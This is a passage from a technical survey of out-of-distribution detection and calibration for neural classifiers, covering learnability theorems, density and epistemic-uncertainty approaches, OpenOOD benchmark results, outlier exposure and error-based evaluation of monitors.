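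Some classifiers lose confidence far from their data. The logits of a radial basis function network are weighted sums of bumps, exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), centred on the training inputs x_l. Far from all of them, every logit is close to 0 and softmax gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also derived a distance that guarantees nearly uniform confidence. With two classes, γ = 1 and class weights that differ by 10 in total, confidence is within 0.01 of an even split once the nearest training input is 2.5 units away. So softmax and classification do not by themselves cause the ReLU result.

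Their repair trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, which are made from shuffled or random pixels and then blurred. At each training step, they also search near each noise image for the point where the classifier is most confident and reduce its confidence there. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets. But the network is still piecewise linear, so the theorem applies beyond the range of pixel values. Outlier exposure has the same limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which the confidence of a network trained with outlier exposure falls just outside the training data and rises again further out.

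Rashid and colleagues change the architecture. They add an extra class whose logit depends on the squares of the activations G_i(x) that feed the last layer:

z_extra(x) = Σ_i w_i G_i(x)² + b, with every w_i positive

The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the activations, while this extra class's logit grows with their squares and must eventually exceed them. Suppose there is a single activation, equal to the distance t, and the logits are 0.5t for "dog", 0 for "cat" and 0.01t² − 3 for the extra class. At distance 10, the network is 99% confident in "dog". The "dog" and extra-class logits cross near distance 55, and at distance 60 the extra class has a probability of 95%. The theorem guarantees a crossing, but not the distance at which it happens. For inputs closer to the training data, the method relies on auxiliary outliers, as the ordinary extra class does.

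Layer normalisation rescales the activations separately for each input, which, as Rashid and colleagues point out, keeps the logits from growing without limit. Batch normalisation does not guarantee this, because its scales are fixed during training. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a related bound for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, averaged over their random starting weights. When they fitted small networks to simple curves, the plain networks continued the local trend past the last data point, while those with layer normalisation levelled off. Their bound depends on how training chooses the weights, because other weights that fit the training data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs.

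However, bounded logits don't guarantee low confidence. A logit gap that never exceeds 10 still allows a confidence of 0.99995, so a network whose logits level off can be as wrong as one whose logits keep growing.

### Learning to reject what one has not seen

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when any algorithm, whatever its architecture, could detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Their algorithm receives labelled in-distribution examples and no OOD examples. It must handle a set of possible situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the algorithm's error in every situation approaches the lowest that its class of classifiers can reach there. A larger set means fewer assumptions about the unseen data.

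If α is the share of inputs that are OOD, and R_in(h) and R_out(h) are the errors of a classifier h on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, learnability requires

min_h [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) min_h R_in(h) + α min_h R_out(h)

Strictly, the best values are infima, since they may be approached but never reached. A single classifier must do as well on each of the two kinds of input as the best classifier specialized for that kind.

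Overlap breaks this condition. Suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unfamiliar ones between 1 and 3. Accepting everything gives no errors on familiar inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is 0. But half of each group lies between 1 and 2, where the two cannot be told apart. If α is one half, the best achievable error is 0.25. If α is 0.1, accepting the overlap is best, with an error of 0.05, and if α is 0.9, rejecting it is best. The training data are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to choose between these policies. If nothing is assumed about the unseen data, the set includes situations like this one, and Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for any class of classifiers that can both accept and reject.

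They then assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, includes a classifier that accepts infinitely many inputs, and includes, for any given input, a classifier that rejects it. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite value is normally enough for success.) They prove similar results for AUROC. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so finiteness alone is little practical help.

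Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found these results hard to reconcile with detectors that work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which Fang and colleagues had required, from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability means that a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every situation in the set. In the non-uniform case, some finite number is enough in each situation, but it depends on the situation and may have no upper limit across the set.

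| Assumption about the inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
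| No overlap, convex region, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum size |

The first row is stronger than the earlier theorem because it holds for every class of classifiers. Suppose every unfamiliar input is the same number between 0 and 1, and familiar inputs are spread over all the other numbers in that range. A perfect detector exists and belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 1, but one cannot identify the number to reject from any finite sample. This example refuted Fang and colleagues' conjecture that such simple classes are learnable whenever they contain a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that no rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all situations without overlap, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If α is 10%, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input already gives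 an error of 10%.

If the gap τ is known, the algorithm accepts every input within distance τ of a training example and rejects the rest, much like nearest-neighbour detection. No unfamiliar input can lie that close to a familiar one, so the algorithm never accepts an OOD input, and more examples reduce the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly rejects. But a learnable problem can still require an impractical number of examples. If familiar inputs fill a cube of side 1 in 100 dimensions and the gap is 0.5, covering the cube takes more than 10^69 examples. Real images occupy a much smaller part of their space, which helps, but nobody knows τ for inputs that have not yet appeared.

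The two papers largely agree on the mathematics. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is possible if the situations that make it impossible are ruled out, so an engineer has to judge whether those situations will occur. A gap between the training data and far-OOD inputs is plausible, but there was no such gap for the dogs whose activations largely overlapped those of cats in the space where the detector measures distance.

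Reducing each input to one score also hides some changes in the input distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a theorem that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021. Unless the score almost always identifies the input exactly, some different distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores. The proof constructs this other distribution by changing how often inputs that share a score occur relative to one another. If street scenes by day and by night get the same scores, a stream of night scenes alone produces the same distribution of scores as a mixture of both. The theorem does not show that a network will encounter such a distribution in use.

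### Why a good density model is not enough

A perfect model of the familiar density p(x) would not settle whether x came from elsewhere. If q(x) is the density of unfamiliar inputs and π their share of the total, Bayes' rule gives

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [q(x) / p(x)]

An input that is rare among familiar inputs can be even rarer among unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussians of standard deviation 1, where familiar inputs have density p(x) with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs have density q(x) with mean 2. The points −2 and 2 have the same familiar density, 0.054, so scoring by density alone can't distinguish them. But the ratio q(x)/p(x), which measures how strongly a point suggests an unfamiliar input, is exp(2x − 2). It is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2, about 3,000 times as high.

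Scoring by the true density gives an AUROC of 0.855 here, while scoring by x gives 0.921, the best possible. If the model must be a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, detection improves as its mean moves towards minus infinity, because its ranking of inputs approaches the ranking by x, even though it fits the familiar data as badly as possible in that limit. Scoring by x works only because the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right. If their mean were −2, it would get an AUROC of 0.079, while the true density would still get 0.855. Density is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where unfamiliar inputs will fall, and it gives the correct ranking if they are spread evenly over the space.

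Whether data are spread "evenly" depends on the coordinates. Suppose the brightness x of familiar images lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that 0.9 is nine times as dense as 0.1. Storing the same data as y = x⁴ changes the density to 1/(2x²), so an image with brightness 0.1 is now 81 times as dense as one with brightness 0.9. The ranking has reversed, although the images are the same. The ratio q(x)/p(x) would not change, because the new coordinates rescale both densities by the same factor.

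These objections matter in practice because generative models did not work well even on ordinary images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They measured bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in an image. A lower number means the image is more likely under the model.

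| Images given to the model trained on CIFAR-10 | Average bits per dimension |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN | 2.389 |

Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to images like those it had trained on. With 3,072 values per image, a difference of one bit per dimension is a factor of about 2^3000 in likelihood. Histograms showed that likelihoods were shifted across the whole set of house-number images, so a few odd images could not explain the result. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, as did Glow when trained on faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

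Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the fault came from the term in Glow's likelihood that measures how the model stretches space, but it persisted in a version where that term is the same for every image. For that version, they could trace the gap in likelihood between the two datasets to the datasets' means and variances and the curvature of the model's density. Lower variance can raise the likelihood of unfamiliar data. For example, if a model has learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, data from that distribution get an average log density of −1.42 per dimension. Unfamiliar data with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 get −1.04, because they lie closer to the peak.

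In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues attributed the failure to the difference between a model's typical set and its regions of highest density. Their test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low compared with that of familiar data. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where likelihood alone had failed.

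Li and colleagues reply that typicality depends on which quantity one checks. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian that illustrated the typical set, the centre has an atypical length, but the average of its coordinates is 0, a typical value. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length, but its average is ten standard deviations from the usual value. Both quantities are legitimate, and one can choose between them only with some idea of what might go wrong.

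The right level of detail also depends on purpose. In another of their examples, the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If the two species are equally common, a model that tracks breeds makes every dog look 100 times as unusual as any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

### Uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is different from being OOD, although it seems better suited to the task because it concerns what the model has not learned. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior over the weights collapses and the model becomes certain of its parameters. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero for every input, including an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier, even though the airplane is still OOD.

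They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept the features of an ImageNet network fixed and put an approximate posterior on only the last layer's weights. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted, and detection worsened until it was close to that of a single network with no epistemic uncertainty.

The argument assumes that data in one region determine the model's behaviour everywhere. Suppose one fits y = wx, with a prior variance of 1 for w and a noise variance of 1, and every training input is 1 or −1. After n examples, the epistemic variance of the prediction at x = 10 is 100 / (1 + n). That is 10 after 9 examples and 0.01 after 9,999, although no training input is near 10. If the model instead has a separate unknown value for each interval of length 1, each with a prior variance of 1, its variance at 10 is still 1 after any number of examples at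 1 and −1. The linear model becomes certain at 10 because the same w determines its predictions in both regions. If the true relation is a straight line, that certainty is justified, and the input at 10 is a harmless covariate shift. The last layer in the three-class test is also linear in its features, so data in one region similarly constrained its predictions elsewhere.

Several recent papers describe epistemic uncertainty in a way that withstands the objection. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty vanishes if the model can represent the truth and its parameters converge to the correct values. It adds that uncertainty can remain large at an out-of-distribution input where the training data do not constrain the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to a finite sample, which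 more data removes, from uncertainty about whether the model is being used within its domain of validity.

Large networks have more parameters than the data can determine. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that in networks with one hidden layer, uncertainty about the weights can persist even with unlimited data. Much of this uncertainty arises because swapping units, or splitting one unit into several copies, changes the weights without changing the network's output for any input. Once the data have identified the function, the predictions no longer vary, even if the weights do. Uncertainty about the weights can help a detector only if different weights give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere.

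Whether a network's posterior includes such weights depends on the prior over functions that its architecture implies. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, found that common architectures imply priors whose uncertainty does not follow the distribution of the training inputs, so even exact Bayesian inference may fail to detect OOD inputs. They also suggest that a prior that stays uncertain away from the data may generalise less well.

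Experiments in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) fit this account. On OOD data, ReLU networks gave probabilities near 0 or 1, and their uncertainty stayed low or zero no matter how many training points they had. Gaussian processes, which specify a prior over functions directly, gave probabilities around 0.5. But their uncertainty fell as training data increased, so a more flexible family doesn't automatically prevent contraction.

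The reply therefore defends the concept better than it defends the methods in use. Li and colleagues are right that a posterior over the weights of a standard classifier need not show that an airplane is unfamiliar, though they are wrong if they mean that no posterior could. Uncertainty scores from such a posterior can still be useful for ranking inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that mutual information was the best of three epistemic measures at separating CIFAR-10 from other images, but warns that this may depend on the shift.

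### Networks trained on very broad data

These results are hard to apply to a network trained on a large part of the internet. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests an epistemic score on image classifiers rather than language models, because it is unclear what counts as out-of-distribution for a language model.

The ReLU theorem is of little use for language models. A language model's input consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, each with a fixed vector, so no one can move the input along a ray to infinity. Most language models also normalise their activations. The proof that confidence must approach 1 therefore doesn't apply, but neither property ensures that confidence will be low on an unfamiliar question.

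The learnability results require some separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is harder to assume when the training data are broad. For example, a question about yesterday's election may match an older one word for word. One objection to using density does not apply to text, because the probability of a token sequence does not depend on a choice of coordinates. But detection still requires a ratio of probabilities, since a rare text from the training distribution can be less probable than a fluent one from elsewhere.

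The contraction argument about epistemic uncertainty is clearest when the features are fixed, as they were in the three-class test. Broader training also changes the features, and may produce ones that distinguish airplanes from dogs before the network is trained to classify either. More data can therefore reduce disagreement between models while making unfamiliar inputs easier to separate by other methods. None of the proofs establishes which effect is larger for a network of a given size, so experiments are needed to find out whether ensemble disagreement persists with scaling.

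## Benchmark tests of detection

In the usual experiment, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, mix its held-out test images with images from another dataset whose classes the network has never learned, and report how well a detector separates the two, using AUROC and FPR@95. Most of these tests use image classifiers, partly because it is easy to find image datasets whose classes don't overlap with the training set's.

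### How OpenOOD groups its test images

For years, researchers chose their own pairs of training and out-of-distribution (OOD) test datasets for each paper. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared the choices in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark specifies four training datasets, the OOD test sets for each, and separate validation images for tuning.

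For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because both show specific objects such as bottles and apples. The far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenery. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K cover so much that nearness in meaning is hard to define, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

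On ImageNet, near-OOD images are by definition harder to detect than far-OOD images. When images are grouped by meaning instead, the far group can be harder. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can also miss many unfamiliar images. MSP reaches an AUROC of 0.880 on the near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, but *AOE* (2026) lists its FPR@95 there as 48%, so it accepts almost half of those images.

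### The best current results

In 2023, ASH was the best detector that needed no retraining of the standard ImageNet network, a ResNet-50. It simplifies the network's last activations before computing an energy score. ASH averaged 0.782 on the near group and 0.957 on the far group. Training the network on more heavily varied images raised these figures to 0.822 and 0.961.

The best recent results are much higher on the near group. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a vision network with 305 million parameters. The table gives the best detector for each of OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets. Mahalanobis++ divides each activation vector by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance.

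| Test set | Group | Best detector | AUROC | FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-hard | near | ViM | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| NINCO | near | Mahalanobis++ | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| iNaturalist | far | ViM | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | far | Mahalanobis++ | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| Textures | far | Mahalanobis++ | 0.941 | 21.2% |

The averages are 0.947 for near and 0.976 for far. They somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of the 21 detectors for each test set after seeing the results, while an engineer has to choose one in advance. A more serious problem is that EVA02-L was trained to classify ImageNet-21K before its final training on ImageNet-1K, and SSB-hard takes its categories from ImageNet-21K. The network had probably already learned to classify many of the objects that are counted as unfamiliar in the test.

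Results on other networks are lower. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports 0.850 on the near group and 0.919 on the far group for one classifier, using a softmax-based score combined with the paper's additional signal. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 0.842 on NINCO and 0.967 on Textures for a detector based on CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the same method separated its images from handwritten digits perfectly but reached only 0.918 on CIFAR-100.

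Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from 655 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Each carries one of the 1,000 class labels but shows something else. For example, a Denison barb, a small striped fish, is labelled as an electric ray. The best detector for EVA02-L accepted 65% of these images as familiar. Every combination of network and detector in the study accepted at least 51%, except when the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects.

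### Whether any detector wins everywhere

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, with one network design and no tuning on unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, but no method beat another on all 16. With a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on only 3 pairs, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few examples.

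Two small synthetic datasets in the plane show why no ranking of detection methods could be universal. In one, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is more confident about them than about familiar points, so MSP has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the other, the unfamiliar points lie close to the boundary, so MSP has an AUROC of 1, but they also lie near a few stray familiar points, which lowers the AUROC of distance to 0.325.

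The finding still holds, including on much larger datasets. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, nearest-neighbour distance was the best score on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 among those that leave training unchanged, at 0.906, but on ImageNet it got 0.711, below MSP. ASH led on ImageNet but fell well below MSP on CIFAR-10. The ranking can change even between two far-OOD sets on the same network. For a ResNet-50, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists Mahalanobis distance at 0.898 on Textures, ahead of MSP at 0.824, but at 0.637 on iNaturalist, where MSP gets 0.884.

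Changing the network can affect the rankings as much. With a ResNet-50, the energy score beat MSP on far-OOD images, by 0.895 to 0.852. With the classifier in *Don't Replace, Complement*, MSP scored 0.823 and energy scored 0.526, which is close to chance. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also finds that rankings do not transfer for networks like CLIP, which classify images by comparing them with class names. In one comparison, the order of three scores reversed when the familiar images changed from infographics to quick drawings.

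Some methods have nevertheless become safer choices than others. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR@95 on seven of the 15 test sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues used with EVA02-L, while six other detectors each had the lowest on at least one set. Mahalanobis++ is a sensible default for networks like EVA02-L, though it may not be the best detector for a new kind of input.

### Where the errors come from

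Li and colleagues tested how much a better score could reduce a detector's error. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and recorded their last-layer activations, or features, for familiar images and for images from an OOD dataset. They then trained a linear classifier on these features to tell the two groups apart and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on OOD images, which a real detector would never have in advance. If even the oracle confuses some images, they argue, the features lack the information needed to tell them apart.

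They next measured how much irrelevant features harm detection. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce the features of both groups to 32, 64, 128 or 256 dimensions. They kept whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. Choosing that number also requires the unfamiliar images, so this too is a measurement and not a usable detector.

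Suppose the oracle's AUROC is 0.92, and that of Mahalanobis distance is 0.72 with all features and 0.86 with the selected ones. (These numbers are invented.) The total error of 0.28 then has three parts:

- 0.08 comes from images whose features do not differ, since the oracle misses them too.
- 0.14 comes from irrelevant features, since it disappears when they are removed.
- 0.06 is left over, and a better distance measure might remove it.

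Selecting features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the useful directions differed from one OOD dataset to the next, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind of OOD data the network will receive. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of images from other ImageNet-21K classes, made the same network worse at detecting textures and the iNaturalist images.

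Rozumnyi and colleagues found similar results with hard photographs they collected. They tested networks that, like CLIP, match images to names. The detectors checked whether an image fit a known class name better than a list of other names. When a language model wrote the other names, the detectors accepted an average of 59% of the unfamiliar images as familiar. When the list held the correct names of the objects in the test, they accepted 14%. The networks had represented most of the differences between familiar and unfamiliar images, but the language model's list lacked the names the detectors needed.

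The oracle is only an approximate limit because it is linear and uses only the last layer. A curved boundary might separate images that it cannot. Still, the activations for familiar and unfamiliar images sometimes overlap heavily. The network whose activations gave an AUROC of only 0.537 for dogs had 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, the classes it was trained on.

Scores based on the outputs fail on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier rightly spreads its confidence across them. In tests by Li and colleagues, output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 0.6. Unfamiliar images can also receive high confidence. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence that it gave real trucks, and a ResNet-50 trained on all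 of ImageNet was as confident about striped textures as about familiar photographs.

Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 above 60% for output scores across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, and MSP alone averaged 66.5%. Random guessing would give 95%, so output scores do better than chance but still miss most unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-OOD, the values ranged from 45% to 86%. Rozumnyi and colleagues later reached 18.8% on that dataset with EVA02-L. Part of the improvement probably comes from the network's earlier training on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. Li and colleagues also found much better detection in networks with that training, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

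The tests also covered text, using BART, a language model that had learned from the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right on 96% of familiar test pairs. With sentence pairs based on image captions, from the SNLI dataset, the FPR@95 was 95% to 96% for all four output scores, no better than guessing. With pairs made from questions and Wikipedia passages, from QNLI, the FPR@95 was 83% to 88%.

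Accepting SNLI inputs could be the right decision, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and a model may classify them correctly. QNLI is a different task, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, so accepting its inputs is harder to defend.

### The price of outlier exposure

Training on unfamiliar images can greatly improve benchmark results, but the improvement depends on the choice of images. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that don't appear in the tests. For CIFAR-100, this outlier exposure gave the best near-OOD result of any method, 0.883. On far-OOD images it scored 0.814, lower than several methods trained without outliers. The training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets, but not the digits or textures among the far-OOD images.

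Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the same outliers, then tested its accuracy under covariate shift. The test images came from two other photograph collections with CIFAR-10's classes and a set of copies corrupted by blur, fog, frost and similar effects. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%. A plausible reason is that it rewards the network for giving even probabilities on a large variety of pictures, and a foggy photograph of a truck may look enough like those pictures that the network no longer labels it a truck.

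An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal this problem. In the OpenOOD results, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images only from 95.1% to 94.6%. An engineer who expects images from new cameras or bad weather should therefore measure accuracy on those images before using outlier exposure.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it rejects

Guérin and colleagues object to this whole design. They advise judging monitors by the model errors they catch, and they call this alternative out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right.

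The experiments used three training datasets and two network designs. Each dataset came with nine sets of altered or unfamiliar images: three with new classes, three with distortions (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. This gave 54 test cases. A simulated perfect out-of-distribution detector missed some of the networks' errors in the tests with new classes. In the tests with distortions and attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

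The proportion of images from new classes in the test makes this objection look weaker than it is. If a classifier is right on 95% of familiar images, and the test has 5,000 familiar images and 5,000 from new classes, the classifier makes 250 errors on the familiar images and 5,000 on the others. A perfect OOD detector flags all the images from new classes and no others, so it catches 95% of the errors. If only 100 of the 10,000 images come from new classes, the classifier makes 495 errors on familiar images and 100 on the others, and the same detector catches 17% of the errors.

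Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its activations fall within the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing a score, also showed a clearer benefit when they counted errors. A researcher who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick one that is worse at catching errors. For the monitors that need a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on the test data, so the absolute results are optimistic.

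The Outside-the-Box monitor caught slightly more errors when misclassified training images were removed before fitting, so that it learned only from images the network handled correctly. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Dario and colleagues adopted this framework for aircraft landing, but defined the scope slightly more loosely, as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate or safe. Some tolerance is necessary because a model never predicts an output such as a runway's position exactly.

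However, some unfamiliar inputs deserve a flag even if the network's answer happens to be right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction whenever the internal features that should support it are absent. It also calls such inputs "out of model scope", but its test concerns how the network reached its answer, not whether the answer is correct. For example, a network might find no runway features in an image and output the centre of the picture, where runways usually are. This may be accurate on a straight approach, but a pilot should not rely on it. A benchmark that credits a monitor only for rejecting errors would penalise it for discarding that prediction.

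Part of the disagreement is about how bad an error is compared with a lost correct answer. Suppose a network is right on 70% of some unfamiliar group of inputs, and the monitor can't tell which 70%. Rejecting 100 of them prevents 30 errors and loses 70 correct answers, which is worthwhile if an error is more than 2.3 times as bad as a lost answer, as it surely is in landing an aircraft. An evaluation based on errors can take this ratio into account, but only if someone has labelled enough of these inputs to know that the figure is 70%. Without such labels, it makes sense to report both measures, and to give more weight to errors when the test inputs resemble those expected in use.

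### Test sets, tuning and artefacts

A benchmark's builders decide which images count as unfamiliar, and that decision can affect the results more than the choice of detector. With the best detector for each test set, the FPR@95 of EVA02-L ranged from 1.2% on iNaturalist to 65% on the mislabelled ImageNet photographs. The iNaturalist images are easy, and the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already misjudged the mislabelled photographs, so neither figure estimates how often the network would miss an unfamiliar object in use.

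The set of familiar test images has errors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators had not assigned to any class. They found that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, 962 did belong to a class, and 980 were too unclear to decide. Most ImageNet benchmarks treat all of these images as familiar, so they count a false alarm when a detector correctly flags one of the 655.

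Tuning can leak information about the test. Early papers often set a detector's constants using images from the same OOD datasets they tested on. Later work usually holds some of those images back for testing, but Lee and Kang's *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) shows that a detector fitted to half of a dataset can still learn to recognise that dataset, and will then do well on the other half without having learned anything about unfamiliar images in general.

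The inflation from the usual procedure was measured by fitting detectors on some OOD datasets and testing them on another that was left out of the fitting. On ImageNet, a score with nothing to tune had an AUROC of 0.891. A linear classifier fitted to the network's features raised this to 0.989 under the usual procedure, but only to 0.917 on held-out datasets. On CIFAR-100, the classifier raised the AUROC from 0.808 to 0.945 under the usual procedure, but lowered it to 0.747 on held-out datasets. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation images did not inflate the results in this way, so the benchmark's own tuning rule seems sound for simple detectors.

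This result also matters for interpreting the oracle that Li and colleagues trained and tested on images from the same OOD dataset. The oracle may have separated some images by characteristics specific to that dataset, such as framing or image quality. In that case, the features contain less information about unfamiliar classes than the oracle's AUROC suggests.

Pretraining can also expose a network to data that the benchmark treats as unfamiliar, as the ImageNet-21K example showed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) avoids this by testing 56 versions of a ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet. Its results therefore provide little evidence about networks with broader training, which most people now use.

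Artefacts can make detection easy regardless of the objects shown. Zhang and colleagues excluded two once-popular test sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because their images contain obvious traces of processing. Subtler differences between collections are harder to remove. To see whether such differences lead detectors to flag familiar classes, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the familiar side of the ImageNet test. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points, and that of MSP fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

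These extra flags are counted as mistakes, since a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. But the classifier's accuracy was only 54% on the enlarged familiar set, compared with 76% on the ordinary test images. It probably misclassified many of the flagged images, and rejecting those would be correct if the monitor were judged on how well it catches the classifier's errors.

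## Experiments on calibration as inputs shift

Under covariate shift, such as fog in photographs, a system can reject unfamiliar inputs or let the classifier answer and rely on its confidence to fall with its accuracy. Researchers test whether confidence falls this way by measuring calibration on familiar inputs and again on altered ones.

### Temperature scaling

The standard way to correct a trained classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

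p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and one below 1 concentrates it. An engineer picks the temperature that makes the correct labels of some held-out familiar examples most probable. The largest logit stays the largest, so the classifier's answers and accuracy don't change. For a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, this adjustment reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. A variant with a separate scale for each class did no better, which suggests that the network was overconfident mostly because of a scale common to all classes.

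Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the later inputs. Suppose that, after temperature scaling, a classifier has 90% accuracy and 90% mean confidence on clear photographs. In fog, its accuracy drops to 60% but its mean confidence drops only to 80%, so it is overconfident by 20 points.

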